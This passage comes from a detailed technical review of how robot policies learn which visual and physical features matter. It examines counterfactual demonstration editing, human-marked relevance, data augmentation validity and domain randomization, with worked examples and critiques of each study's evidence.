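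minimise over Δφ: Σᵢⱼ 1[Φ(s₀′)ᵢⱼ ≠ Φ(s₀ᶜᶠ)ᵢⱼ]

subject to |aₜᶜᶠ − aₜʰ| < ε for every step t.

The index i ranges over objects and j over concepts, and the bracket adds 1 for each concept that differs between the two scenes. The policy takes action aₜᶜᶠ in the edited scene, and the human took action aₜʰ in the real one.

Suppose the list for the kitchen has three concepts: the mug's material (ceramic, metal or glass), the tablecloth's colour (white, blue or green) and a bowl (present or absent). The robot has crashed in a scene with a glass mug, a blue cloth and a bowl. The user guides the arm to the mug, closes the gripper and brings the mug over. Changing nothing reproduces the crash, so it breaks the constraint. Five edits change a single concept. The policy still crashes with a white cloth, a green cloth or no bowl, but with a ceramic mug it moves as the user did at every step. Changing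 both the mug and the cloth would also work, but the search picks the material alone because that changes only one concept.

The user now watches the robot fail with the glass mug and succeed with the ceramic one, and says that the material shouldn't matter. The software turns the single demonstration into three versions, one each with a glass, ceramic and metal mug, and pairs them all with the same arm movements.

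The search gives better evidence about the policy than an onlooker's guess because it changes one thing and observes the effect. It also treats the policy as a black box and needs no record of its training data. But there may be more than one answer. If the policy failed because glass is hard to make out against a blue cloth, switching to either a ceramic mug or a white cloth might be enough for it to succeed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that several changes may work, and they show the result to the user partly to check the inference.

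The constraint is also strict. A policy that gripped the ceramic mug by the rim would fail the test if the user had taken it by the handle, and so would one that followed the same path a little more slowly. Peng and colleagues mention a less strict alternative, a measure that compares whole trajectories.

### The concept list and the image editor

DFA assumes that the designers have two things. The first is a list of concepts that includes at least some of those that affect the policy's behaviour. They need to know that colour may vary, for example, but not which colours this user's home contains. The second is an image editor that can change any concept on the list without changing the rest of the scene. It must be able to turn a red object orange and to add or remove an object.

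When the cause of a failure isn't on the list, the search may find no edit that works. The user can then conclude that something else was responsible, such as an object's position, but DFA can't identify the cause. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be hard to draw up for real rooms because they contain so much clutter. They ran all their experiments in three simple simulated environments whose objects, shapes and colours they knew in advance.

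The search is brute force, running the policy on one edited scene after another until it succeeds. In VIMA, an object can have any of 29 shapes and 81 colours, so a scene with one object to move and one target allows 2 × (28 + 80) = 216 single changes. If no single change is enough, there are 16,144 ways to change two concepts at once, not counting edits that add or remove objects. Peng and colleagues shorten the search by first checking whether an object's presence affects the policy, and trying different shapes and colours only if it does. They suggest that a model trained on earlier failures could learn which concepts to try first.

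The user's answer is coarse too. DFA can treat a concept as irrelevant for one particular value or for all values, so a user who would accept a blue or green mug, but not a red one, cannot say so.

### Twenty people and twelve failures

Peng and colleagues tested steps 3 and 4 in person with 20 people at MIT, about a quarter of whom had a technical background. Each participant judged 12 failures. Three came from a navigation game in which an agent moves to a coloured goal, three from a grid world with a key, a door and a goal, and six from VIMA. In some failures an object's colour or shape had changed, in some a distractor had appeared, and in some the cause was not on the concept list.

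Participants first watched the failed attempt and named the concept they thought was responsible. They then saw a counterfactual demonstration and answered again. An answer counted as correct only if it named both the right object and the right concept. For a new distractor, the answer had to include all of the distractor's visual features. If the cause was not on the list, the correct answer was "none".

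Across 240 responses, people were significantly more accurate with the counterfactuals than without them in all three environments (p < .001). The gain was largest in VIMA, which has by far the longest list of possible causes. This makes sense because a longer list gives people without the counterfactuals more to consider, while people who see them only have to spot what differs between two scenes.

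The reported p-value is hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues call the study between-subject, meaning that different people took part in each condition, but they describe the same people answering before and after seeing the counterfactual. Some of the improvement could therefore come from answering a second time. Their chi-squared test assumes independent responses, but each person gave several. The study also used an automatic demonstrator, rather than the participants, to supply the correct behaviour, so it doesn't show how well the search works when a user's demonstration is clumsy or unusual.

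The same participants also judged whether the concept should matter. Each task had either a broad goal ("go to any goal") or a specific one ("go to the yellow goal"). When the goal was specific, the changed colour was relevant, so participants should have rejected the suggestion that the robot could ignore it. They did so 79 per cent of the time. Their answers differed between broad and specific goals (p < .001), so they weren't simply approving every suggestion from the software.

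In the remaining 21 per cent of cases, people accepted a relevant feature as irrelevant. In a home, DFA would then copy the demonstration across every value of that feature. For a colour in VIMA, one mistaken answer would produce 80 misleading examples from a single correct one. In the study, about half of the changes to objects and distractors were relevant. With a similar mix, a 21 per cent error rate would affect roughly one in ten failures caused by such changes.

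It is hard to tell how often real users would make this mistake. The participants were applying goals that the experimenters had written out, which made the answer easier to find than an unspoken preference would be, but people may know their own wishes better than they remember someone else's instructions. In the study, one answer in five was wrong when the feature mattered, and in a pilot nobody succeeded unaided. The Robot Report, a robotics news site, was therefore too generous when it wrote that users could easily identify what can change without affecting the task. The answers were still good enough to be useful, because more accurate answers led to more efficient fine-tuning than random augmentation did.

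### Marking the parts of the image that matter

In DFA, people are asked about a feature after the robot has failed. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier method, EXPAND ("explanation augmented feedback"), in which people point out what matters while the agent is still learning. Every few episodes, a person watches a recording of the agent, judges its actions as good or bad, and draws boxes around the parts of the image that matter for the decision. The software then blurs everything outside the boxes and trains the agent to act on the blurred image as it would on the original.

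The agents in these experiments estimate a value Q(s, a), the total reward they can expect after taking action a in state s, and choose the action with the highest value. The judgements adjust these values directly. If the person calls an action good, training raises its value towards that of the agent's current favourite. If the person calls the favourite bad, training pushes its value below that of the runner-up. The software applies both rules to the original image and to five versions with different amounts of blur. A further penalty discourages any difference between the values for the original and for the blurred versions:

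L_I = (1/g) Σᵢ (1/|A|) Σₐ ‖Q(s, a) − Q(fᵢ(s), a)‖,

where fᵢ(s) is the i-th blurred version, g is the number of versions and |A| is the number of possible actions. The penalty is zero when blurring the background never changes the agent's estimates. In tests that left out either the penalty or the judgements on blurred images, agents still beat those trained on good-or-bad judgements alone, but the two together worked best.

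Guan and colleagues chose blur because it hides detail without adding anything new. A black patch could be mistaken for an object, such as the destination in their taxi game, which is a black square.

The researchers tested EXPAND on the taxi game and four Atari games. To run many comparable trials, they replaced the human with trained models, which judged the actions, and hand-written programs, which marked the relevant objects, such as the ball and paddles in *Pong*. In the taxi game and *Pong*, EXPAND reached near-optimal play with 35 per cent less experience than methods that used only good-or-bad judgements. In the driving game *Enduro*, it consistently scored above 60 after 80,000 steps, while DQN-TAMER, one of those methods, needed 120,000. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, EXPAND did no better than the simplest baseline.

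Blurring or randomly cropping the whole image, ignoring the boxes, didn't help and made some agents worse. Guan and colleagues altered only images on which the person (or program) had given feedback, so the number of altered situations was comparable. This is evidence that knowing where to vary the image is useful. It is weaker evidence against broad randomization, because blurring the whole screen in *Pong* also blurs the ball, whereas a simulator can randomize the background and leave the important objects sharp.

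The boxes were far more reliable for training the agent to give the same answer when the background changes than for controlling its attention. Guan and colleagues tried two ways of controlling attention. One trained a separate network to predict where a person would draw the boxes, then filtered the image with those predictions. It did better than good-or-bad feedback only in *Pong* and did worse in the more complex games. The other penalized the agent whenever its internal measure of attention differed from the boxes, and the agent failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games.

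The only test with real people was on *Enduro*, with three graduate students. An object detector outlined the cars and lanes automatically, so the students mostly had to deselect the ones that didn't matter. Each judgement also applied to the frames shown over the previous two seconds or so. In at most 30 minutes, the students gave an average of 2,026 judgements with explanations, about 16 per cent fewer than the 2,405 they gave without them, but the agents learned considerably better with the explanations. The test shows that the interface works for three trained volunteers, but it provides little evidence of how ordinary users would cope.

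EXPAND needs only a box around an object, not a list of concepts or an editor that can turn glass into ceramic. But a box only marks a region as relevant, without specifying which of its properties matter. A person teaching the mug robot would draw a box around the mug, and EXPAND would leave everything inside it unchanged, including the material. The robot might learn to ignore the tablecloth and still crash when given a glass mug. EXPAND also doesn't diagnose the policy, since it blurs all the unmarked regions whether or not the agent was relying on them.

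### Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant

A person can also list the relevant features in words and leave out the rest. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* that leaving a feature out is informative. For example, someone who says they chose a mushroom for its colour and shape implies that its weight didn't matter. Their method learns a reward function, which scores how much the user would like each option, rather than a robot policy. Like a policy, the score can depend on the wrong features.

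The method asks the user to choose between two items and describe what mattered. It then creates new comparisons by swapping the features the user didn't mention and keeping the user's choice. For example, suppose the user prefers ⟨0, 1⟩ to ⟨10, 2⟩ because of the first feature, perhaps poison content. The method adds a comparison between ⟨0, 2⟩ and ⟨10, 1⟩ and assumes that the user would prefer ⟨0, 2⟩.

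This is more cautious than DFA's copying, which extends an irrelevant concept to every value it can take. Peng, Sun and colleagues considered doing the same but used only the two values shown to the user, because a feature that didn't matter for this choice might matter for another. For example, a shopper comparing two cheap mushrooms may not mention price but would still care about it if one were expensive.

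They compared the effort each form of question took in a study with 36 people, 12 per form. People who had to state a preference on every feature of every mushroom found the task harder and took longer than people who only chose between mushrooms. Describing the important features in words as well as choosing did not significantly increase reported difficulty or time taken, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest increase in either. As in the DFA study, the experimenters gave participants their goals, so the results don't show whether people can list the features behind their own preferences.

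### Explaining a demonstration while giving it

In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the teacher gives such explanations during the demonstration. The paper's example is a robot learning to put a cup under a coffee machine. If a bowl always stands beside the cup during demonstrations, the robot may learn to reach for a spot next to the bowl. To prevent this, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and says phrases such as "pick up the cup" while moving the arm.

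They show with a linear policy why extra information of this sort is necessary. Let the rows of a matrix M be the robot's observations, W* the weights the teacher has in mind, and U = MW* the demonstrated actions. If some observations always vary together, there are non-zero weights V for which MV = 0. Then

M(W* + V) = MW* = U,

so W* + V reproduces every demonstration as well as W* does. When the cup and the bowl always move together, following the cup and following the bowl are two such solutions. More demonstrations of the same kind cannot separate them, but a teacher who says "the cup" can.

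Dai and colleagues also argue that the number of demonstrations needed rises exponentially with the number of features the policy uses, but their own formula suggests slower growth. In the linear case, the variance of each estimated weight is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of samples. The total variance over d features is then proportional to d/N, so keeping it constant requires N to grow only in proportion to d. Removing features still saves demonstrations, but not as many as they claim.

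CIVIL trains the robot in two stages. In the first, an image-recognition model finds the objects that the teacher marked or mentioned, and the software blacks out the rest of the image. A network then learns to extract features from these masked images that capture the markers' positions and anything else that helps predict the teacher's actions, such as whether a light is on. In the second stage, another network learns to produce the same features from the unmasked images. The software paints the markers out of the recordings, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor instructions.

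In principle, the second stage could reintroduce the shortcut. If every full image shows the bowl beside the cup, the second network can learn to predict the cup's features from the bowl. Dai and colleagues partly address this with what they call play data, extra images of differently arranged scenes with the relevant objects identified but no demonstrated actions. Moving the cup away from the bowl in these images would break the link without anyone having to steer the arm again.

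They first tested CIVIL in simulation. In one task, the robot had to pick up a red block that had always been on the left or right of the table during the demonstrations. With 120 demonstrations, it almost always picked up the block from the middle as well. The five alternatives succeeded there less than 20 per cent of the time. Part of this advantage may come from the play data, which showed randomly arranged scenes. The simulator also supplied perfect object positions and outlines, which no real teacher could provide.

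Dai and colleagues trained a real robot arm in scenes with deliberately misleading links. For instance, a yellow cup always stood behind the button the robot had to press, and a tomato can was always in view when it had to stir vegetables. The tests broke these links. After 20 demonstrations per task (10 for the button), CIVIL did better than both comparison methods on all four tasks. One of those methods also received information about which objects mattered, but it had to find them again during the task. It succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time, partly because it lost track of objects once the gripper touched them, a problem that a robot avoids if it learns during training what to ignore.

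Ten students then taught the robot to place a cup under a coffee machine. Each had five minutes with markers and speech and five minutes without. They managed about 9 demonstrations with markers and speech and 11 without. Dai and colleagues pooled the recordings and trained a CIVIL policy and an ordinary behaviour cloning policy, each on seven minutes of data. They repeated this three times and tested each policy in nine arrangements. Although CIVIL had fewer demonstrations for the same teaching time, its policies brought the cup to the machine more than 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for behaviour cloning.

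Ignoring clutter may explain only part of CIVIL's advantage. The cup always started in the same place, yet the ordinary policy failed to pick it up in 48 per cent of tests, against 15 per cent for CIVIL. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the markers, which give the robot the exact positions of the important objects during training. That information would improve a policy's precision even in a scene with nothing misleading.

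The students found the markers and speech easy to use, but eight of the ten had worked with robots before, and the task had only two relevant objects. Dai and colleagues note that in more complex tasks a teacher might forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one. They suggest that the robot could remind and question the teacher during the demonstration.

Forgetting is the more serious mistake in CIVIL, since the software blacks out whatever the teacher doesn't mention. EXPAND has a similar weakness because it blurs anything the person doesn't mark. Three of the five people in DFA's pilot made this kind of omission. In DFA, however, the search proposes a specific concept and the user judges only that one, so the user doesn't have to remember a complete list.

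## When changing a feature should change the action

DFA copies a demonstration onto edited images and keeps the original arm movements. In simulated reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy acts in each changed scene, and the simulator computes a new reward from the result. Akkaya and colleagues rewarded their robot hand for moving the cube closer to its target, with a bonus of 5 for each target reached and a penalty of 20 for each drop. If the simulator made the cube more slippery and the hand dropped it using its usual grip, the policy lost 20 points. Training then pushed the policy towards another grip, without anyone having to know beforehand which grip would work.

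A recording offers no second attempt. Software that repaints a recorded mug has to pair the new image with an action, and the only one available is the demonstrator's. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, call the condition that makes this valid *optimality invariance*. An alteration τ of the observation o satisfies it if

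Q(o, a) = Q(τ(o), a) for every action a,

where Q(o, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a. The best action for the original image is then also the best for the altered one. Cropping the edges of an image satisfies the condition if they show only background. Rotating or flipping the image may not, unless the software adjusts the action to match. When the condition holds, keeping the action works well: on two physical robots, *ReShoot* produced successes on object colours where policies trained only on the recordings had scored zero.

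The condition applies whenever nothing recomputes the right answer after the change. This includes reinforcement learning if the software alters a stored image but keeps the stored action and reward.

### Red on the left, blue on the right

Suppose a red object lies 10 centimetres to the left of the gripper and a blue one 10 centimetres to the right. Told to "go to the red one", the demonstrator moves left, so the recorded action is −10. If the software swaps the colours and keeps the action, the new example shows red on the right but a move to the left. From these two examples, the policy would learn to go left regardless of the colours.

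A careful demonstrator would also record the opposite arrangement, with red on the right and an action of +10. Recolouring both recordings gives four examples:

| Image | Action | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| red left, blue right | −10 | recorded |
| blue left, red right | −10 | recoloured |
| blue left, red right | +10 | recorded |
| red left, blue right | +10 | recoloured |

Each image now appears twice, once with each action, so left and right look equally correct. For either image, the squared error of an action a is

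(a + 10)² + (a − 10)² = 2a² + 200,

which is smallest at a = 0. The policy heads for the empty space between the objects. More demonstrations wouldn't help, because recolouring would split them in the same way. A smaller share of false examples does less damage. If one example in four has the wrong action, the best compromise when red is on the left is ¾ × (−10) + ¼ × 10 = −5, which takes the gripper halfway to the red object.

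*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result. If a model must give the same output for a group of inputs, such as all recolourings of a scene, its best output under squared error is the mean of the correct answers across the group. Its average error is then at least the variance of those answers (100 in this example). The theorem covers networks with this restriction built in, but the recoloured examples push an ordinary network towards the same answer. A policy that picks one of several possible actions instead of averaging them would reach an object, but would choose the right one only half the time.

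Now suppose a simulator swaps the colours at random and gives a reward of 1 for reaching the red object. A policy that always goes left earns ½ on average, and one that heads for the middle earns nothing. Only a policy that uses colour can earn 1 every time, even though the same recolouring made colour useless in the recordings. This is because the reward depends on colour. If the designers had rewarded reaching the left-hand object instead, the policy would have learned to ignore colour.

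### Measured cases

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, ran an experiment very close to this example. They fine-tuned SmolVLA, a pretrained model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, on 240 demonstrations of a real arm picking up a red or a blue ball as instructed. One version trained on unaltered images. A second trained on images with random changes in saturation, brightness, contrast, sharpness and hue, where the hue could shift far enough to turn red into any other colour. The third had the same changes except that hue stayed fixed. Each version had 80 trials under normal lighting. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

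| Training images | Success rate | Successes | Failures with the wrong ball | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.8% | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| Varied, including hue | 48.8% | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| Varied, hue fixed | 95.0% | 76 | 0 | 4 |

When hue was randomized too, the robot took the wrong ball almost as often as it succeeded, which is what guessing would produce. Its other failures fell from 15 to 4, so it was also better at handling whichever ball it chose. Holding hue constant kept that benefit and restored the robot's ability to tell the balls apart.

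The damage didn't show on a standard benchmark. In one set of simulated tasks, a model trained with the hue changes succeeded 89.8 per cent of the time, against 89.4 per cent for a model trained on unaltered images. When Watanabe and colleagues converted the test images to grey, the model trained with hue changes scored 90.5 per cent, while the other fell to 10.0 per cent. Robots in this benchmark rarely have to choose between objects of the same shape by colour, so ignoring colour didn't lower the score. A test for this kind of damage needs two objects that differ only in the feature concerned.

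The same work found no clear effect on a second pretrained model, π0.5, which confused the balls even when it trained on unaltered images and so had little ability to lose. Its success rates for the three versions were 47.5, 40.0 and 51.3 per cent, too close to separate with 80 trials each. Red and pink balls differ mainly in saturation and brightness, both of which the fixed-hue version varied widely, yet that version unexpectedly succeeded in 82.5 per cent of 40 trials, against 65.0 per cent for unaltered images. This is possibly because the software alters the whole image at once, so the red ball usually remains more saturated than the pink one. A shift in hue also preserves the angle between red and blue on the colour wheel, but the policy apparently didn't learn to use it.

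Adjusting the action doesn't always make an augmentation valid. Wang and colleagues tested a policy whose network mirrors the robot's action whenever the image is mirrored. This is correct for stacking a triangle on a cube, but wrong for a sorting task in which the red cube must always go to the left and the yellow triangle to the right, because the mirrored action sends each object to the wrong side. If a fraction c of the episodes are stacking and the rest are sorting, the policy's theoretical maximum success rate is 0.5 + 0.5c. The measured success rates, averaged over four training runs, closely followed this limit, while an ordinary network did about equally well on every mixture.

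The researchers then gave the two sides of the sorting area different shades of grey. Mirroring a scene now put the shades on the wrong sides, which never happened in the real task, so the mirrored action no longer contradicted any correct one. The network trained with mirroring still reached only 71.5 per cent, against 99.5 per cent for the ordinary one. It had to learn which shades belonged to which side, while the ordinary network could tell left from right directly. An alteration can therefore reduce performance by removing an easy cue, even when it creates no contradictory examples.

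A policy can't learn the right action from a correct reward if its network can't represent that action. In an experiment from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022), the environment randomly reflected the camera image at every step without changing the right action. A reinforcement learner whose network had to reflect its action whenever the image was reflected barely learned, but one with an ordinary network still learned a useful policy. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) also describes a grid with obstacles where a false assumption of symmetry causes large errors in the estimated value of a few squares. Because each square's value depends on the squares the agent can reach from it, the errors spread to the surrounding area and lead to poor moves there.

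### Three kinds of factor

The validity of a variation depends on which of three kinds of factor it changes:

| Kind of factor | Example | Does the best action change? | Is the recorded action still valid? | What the policy should learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant appearance | colour of the mug, when any mug will do | no | yes | to ignore it |
| Relevant appearance | the colour the user asked for | yes, because the target changes | no | to look for it |
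| Hidden physics | mass, friction | often, though the goal stays the same | not reliably | to infer it from movement, or to act in a way that works across the range |

Image editing can't give a robot experience with physical properties that aren't visible, such as weight. A heavier mug might slip out of the recorded grip, but an edited video would still show the arm carrying it away. The robot needs new attempts, either in a simulator or with a real heavy mug.

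ADR for control mostly varies hidden physics. OpenAI's system varied appearance only for the separate vision network, which learns from labels instead of rewards. The simulator could change the lighting and keep the label, because lighting doesn't move the cube. But sticker colours show which way the cube is facing, so if the red and blue faces exchanged colours, the old orientation label would be wrong. The list of visual variations includes a "Material Fixed Hue Randomizer", which shifts hues within a radius, presumably to keep the faces distinguishable.

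DFA mostly varies irrelevant appearance, so it competes only partly with ADR and more directly with broad randomization of images, as in the work of Tobin and colleagues. A robot that fails to recognize a glass mug needs more varied images, while one that recognizes the mug but lets it slip needs practice with different levels of friction. Changing the mug from ceramic to glass may cause both problems, and then DFA's copies are valid only if the grip the user demonstrated also holds mugs of the other materials.

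Recomputing the reward for each change in physics makes the training correct for the simulated world, which may differ from the real one. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that implausible or inconsistent combinations of parameters can "teach the wrong invariances". If a simulator draws the size and mass of mugs independently, for example, large mugs are as likely to be light as small ones. The policy then learns that size doesn't predict weight, although in a kitchen it often does. Lee recommends plausible ranges that account for how the parameters depend on one another.

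### Who decides what is relevant

Relevance depends on the user, as Peng and colleagues illustrate with the glass mug, so no measurement of the image can settle it.

In simulation, the designers still have to make this judgement when they write the reward. If they reward reaching a goal of any colour and vary the colours widely, the policy learns to ignore colour and will fail a user who wants the yellow goal. ADR wouldn't detect the mistake, because the policy would keep scoring well on the designers' reward.

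The instruction sometimes indicates which features should affect the action. *Augment the Pairs* (2023), on matching phrases to parts of an image, doesn't change an image's colours when the caption contains a colour word, and doesn't flip the image when the caption contains "left" or "right". A robot version of this rule would keep colours fixed for "go to the red one" and vary them for "go to the ball". It would miss the user's unstated preferences, such as whether "my mug" can be glass.

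Another option is to vary colour only as a change of light would. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) proposes this for image recognition, where ignoring colour helps to identify cars but makes birds and vegetables harder to identify. This method still assumes that lighting is irrelevant, but that is safer than assuming that an object's own colour is irrelevant.

### Two ways for a diagnosis to be wrong

Calling a relevant feature irrelevant makes the software add false examples to the training data, often many for each correct one, and the policy can lose an ability it already had. People in the DFA study rejected 79 per cent of suggestions to ignore a relevant feature, but a mistake they miss is hard to find later with the same method. Once a policy ignores colour, recolouring the scene doesn't change its actions, so DFA can't find a colour change that turns failure into success. Repairing the policy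 requires new demonstrations in which colour determines the action.

If the user fails to identify a feature as irrelevant, the policy keeps its existing weakness. For example, if the user wrongly says that the mug's material matters, DFA makes no copies and fine-tunes the policy on the single demonstration. The robot may crash again with another unfamiliar material, but the user will see the failure and can correct the answer in the next round.

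For this reason, it often makes sense to leave a doubtful feature alone. Let p be the probability that the feature is relevant, B the benefit of fixing a real weakness and C the cost of corrupting the data. Copying the demonstration is worthwhile on average when

(1 − p)B > pC, or p < B / (B + C).

If corruption does three times as much harm as a successful fix does good, the software should make the copies only when p is below 25 per cent. The ratio depends on the task. Confusing two medicine bottles could be far worse than failing to pick one up, but if the robot smashes a glass every time it fails, leaving the weakness in place is harmful too.

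Varying a relevant feature in a simulator is less risky, provided the reward depends on the feature. This creates no false examples, but the policy must learn to handle more situations.

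## How too much variation harms learning, and the remedies

A policy that has to handle more situations can do worse even when every training example is valid. There may be no single way of acting that suits them all. Early attempts may fail so often that the policy has little to learn from, or training may become unstable. A policy that learns to cope with wide variation may still perform worse in ordinary conditions. These problems have different remedies, and reducing the variation is only one of them.

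### One action for every value

Suppose a robot lifts mugs of different weights, and the right grip force is 10 + x newtons, where x is uniformly distributed between −w and w. The robot can't sense x, so it has to use the same force, 10 + a, for every mug. Its average squared error is

E[(a − x)²] = a² + w²/3,

because x has mean 0 and variance w²/3. The best choice is a = 0, which still leaves a loss of w²/3. With w = 3 the loss is 3, and with w = 6 it is 12, so doubling the range quadruples it. More training doesn't help. The arithmetic resembles that of the recoloured objects, but here no example is false. The policy just lacks the information that would tell one mug from another.

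Squared error penalizes gripping too hard and too softly equally. If a dropped mug is worse than a tight grip, the best force is higher. For example, if each newton too little is penalized nine times as heavily as each newton too much, the best force is enough for 90 per cent of mugs, which gives a = 0.8w. Such a policy, which researchers call *conservative*, squeezes an average mug 2.4 newtons too hard when w = 3 and 4.8 newtons too hard when w = 6.

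A wide range does less harm to a robot with memory. Suppose the robot can adjust its grip over 100 time steps. Each step gives it a measurement of x with a random error of variance 1, and it acts on the average of the measurements so far. On the first step it has none, so its expected loss is w²/3. After n measurements the expected loss is 1/n, whatever the range. With w = 3, the losses over the episode add up to about 3 + 5.2 = 8.2, compared with 300 for a robot without memory. Doubling the range raises these totals to about 17 and 1,200. For the robot with memory, a wider range increases only the loss on the first step. OpenAI's simulated hand behaved somewhat like this, since its first flip of the cube was slower than the later ones.

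### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, prove general results about policies with memory. They model the simulator as a set of M environments with the same states, actions and rewards but different physics. Each training episode takes place in one of them, chosen at random with equal probability. They assume that one environment in the set matches the real world exactly, but nobody knows which. Their measure of success is

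Gap(π) = V* − V^π,

where V* is the total reward that the best possible policy would earn in the real environment over an episode of H steps, and V^π is what policy π earns there. (The performance gap defined earlier compares one policy in two environments, whereas this one compares two policies in the same environment.) The gap can't exceed H.

For the policy with the highest average reward across the set, they prove two upper bounds, up to a constant factor:

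- D√(M³ H log(MH)) for any finite set of environments;
- D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ if every pair of environments differs clearly, by at least δ, in what follows from some action in some state.

S is the number of states, and D is the *diameter*, a limit on the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other by the best route. In the first bound, the loss per step shrinks roughly as 1/√H, so making the episode 100 times longer cuts it to about a tenth. The second bound grows only with the cube of log H, because the policy can identify its environment early and then act almost optimally. Chen and colleagues also prove that for any policy, the gap is at least of order √(DMH) in some set of M environments, so growth with √H is unavoidable in general.

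Their proof shows why randomizing over more environments weakens the guarantee. It starts with a policy that tries a few informative actions, rules out the environments that don't fit the results, and then acts on what remains. If this policy loses at most C in every environment, its average loss is at most C. The policy from randomized training has at least as high an average reward, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses across all M environments add up to at most MC. In the worst case, all of that loss falls in the one environment that matches reality.

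When parameters vary continuously, 1/ν replaces M in the bound, where ν is the probability that training draws an environment close to the real one. The bound also requires the policy's performance to change smoothly between neighbouring environments. If designers double the ranges of d independent parameters, ν shrinks by a factor of 2^d, or about 131,000 for 17 parameters. This is a worst-case bound, so the policy's actual performance may decline far less. But a bound larger than H guarantees nothing, and wide ranges in many dimensions soon make it that large.

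The conditions also exclude some familiar robot tasks. A finite diameter means the robot can recover from any mistake, but it can't recover from smashing the mug. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition the gap can grow in proportion to H. The gap can also grow this way for a policy without memory, as in the grip example, where the policy lost the same amount at every step.

### When early attempts rarely succeed

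Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the best policy for the randomized environments. But reinforcement learning has to find it by trial and error, and wide variation can make early successes very rare. For example, a policy early in training might succeed once in 100 episodes under nominal conditions. If five parameters vary and the policy can succeed only when each falls in the easier half of its range, the success rate drops to one in 100 × 2⁵ = 3,200 episodes. When completing the task is the only reward, training then gets almost no feedback on how to improve the policy.

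Akkaya and colleagues tested whether ADR's gradual widening is necessary or a policy could train on the final ranges from the start. They took the ranges that ADR had reached in the block task at four stages (Small, Medium, Large and XL), fixed them, and trained a new policy from scratch on each. All the policies trained for the same time and were scored in simulation on the manually chosen ranges from 2018. The policy trained with ADR reached a high score much sooner than those trained on fixed ranges, and the wider the fixed ranges, the longer learning took. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that a policy would never learn from scratch if the task were hard enough and the ranges wide enough, but in their experiment wide ranges only delayed learning.

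Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, found that broad randomization from the start was worse than none in a box-pushing task. Their robot arm had to push a box to within 3 centimetres of a target without knowing where the box's centre of mass was. They randomized 17 parameters, including the box's mass, its friction with the table, and the damping and friction of the arm's joints. The ten policies trained on the full ranges from the start succeeded in 0.02 per cent of trials in simulation and in none of 30 on the real robot, where they left the box 23 centimetres from the target on average. Policies trained without any randomization succeeded in 4 of 30 real trials and left the box 8 centimetres away on average.

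The usual remedy is a *curriculum*, which starts with easy conditions and makes them harder as the policy improves. ADR is one example. Hermann, Argus and colleagues (2019) developed another in *Adaptive Curriculum Generation from Demonstrations for Sim-to-Real Visuomotor Control*. Their robot arm learned to stack small blocks or put one in a box, with a reward only for finishing the task. They recorded ten demonstrations per task and began many training episodes near the end of a demonstration, where success was a few movements away. As the policy improved, the starting points moved back towards the beginning.

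The same system controls the randomization with a coefficient between 0 and 1 that scales how much the colours, lighting, camera position and physics vary. After each round of training, the coefficient rises by 0.002 if the policy succeeds more than 60 per cent of the time and falls by 0.002 if it succeeds less than 40 per cent of the time. Keeping success near one half makes sense because training works by comparing attempts that went well with attempts that went badly. If p is the success rate, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but less than 0.05 when p is 0.05.

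The finished policies stacked blocks in 91 per cent of simulated trials and 12 of 20 real ones, and put a block in the box in 94 per cent of simulated trials and 17 of 20 real ones. Hermann and colleagues report that too much randomization at the start slowed training and could prevent learning. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of randomization, because the policies trained at full difficulty also faced bouncier blocks and other harder versions of the task from the beginning.

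A curriculum can't help with settings in which the task is impossible. Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues deliberately included such settings in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019), when they trained two simulated walking robots, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "half-cheetah". Some of their ranges extended to negative sizes and friction. A policy trained uniformly over a wide range performed poorly in settings where policies trained for each setting alone did well. Unlike the robot with the mugs, this policy received the physical parameters as an input, so missing information can't explain its poor performance. More likely, it used much of its limited training and capacity on settings it couldn't master.

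Their remedy is to learn the distribution p_φ from which training draws its settings z. It starts from a wide distribution p and adjusts φ to maximise

E_{z∼p}[J(z) log p_φ(z)] − α D_KL(p ‖ p_φ),

where J(z) is the reward the policy earns in setting z. The first term makes training draw more often from settings where the policy earns a lot. The second penalizes p_φ for moving too far from p, because otherwise it could settle on a few easy settings and ignore the rest. For the size of the hopper's torso, the range started at −0.1 to 0.2 and shrank to roughly 0 to 0.09, close to the range in which the task can be solved. The upper limit differed little across seven training runs.

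### Hard settings that training keeps forgetting

A drawback of concentrating on settings where the policy does well is that they may need the least practice. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, instead concentrate on settings where it does poorly. They found that drawing settings uniformly from their ranges produced inconsistent policies. In a simulated task where an arm pushes a puck, the policy learned to handle difficult settings early in training but later lost the ability. In a reaching task with eight randomized parameters, results varied widely between training runs. They attribute both problems to the random mixture of easy and hard settings, which makes the policy repeatedly learn and unlearn the same behaviour.

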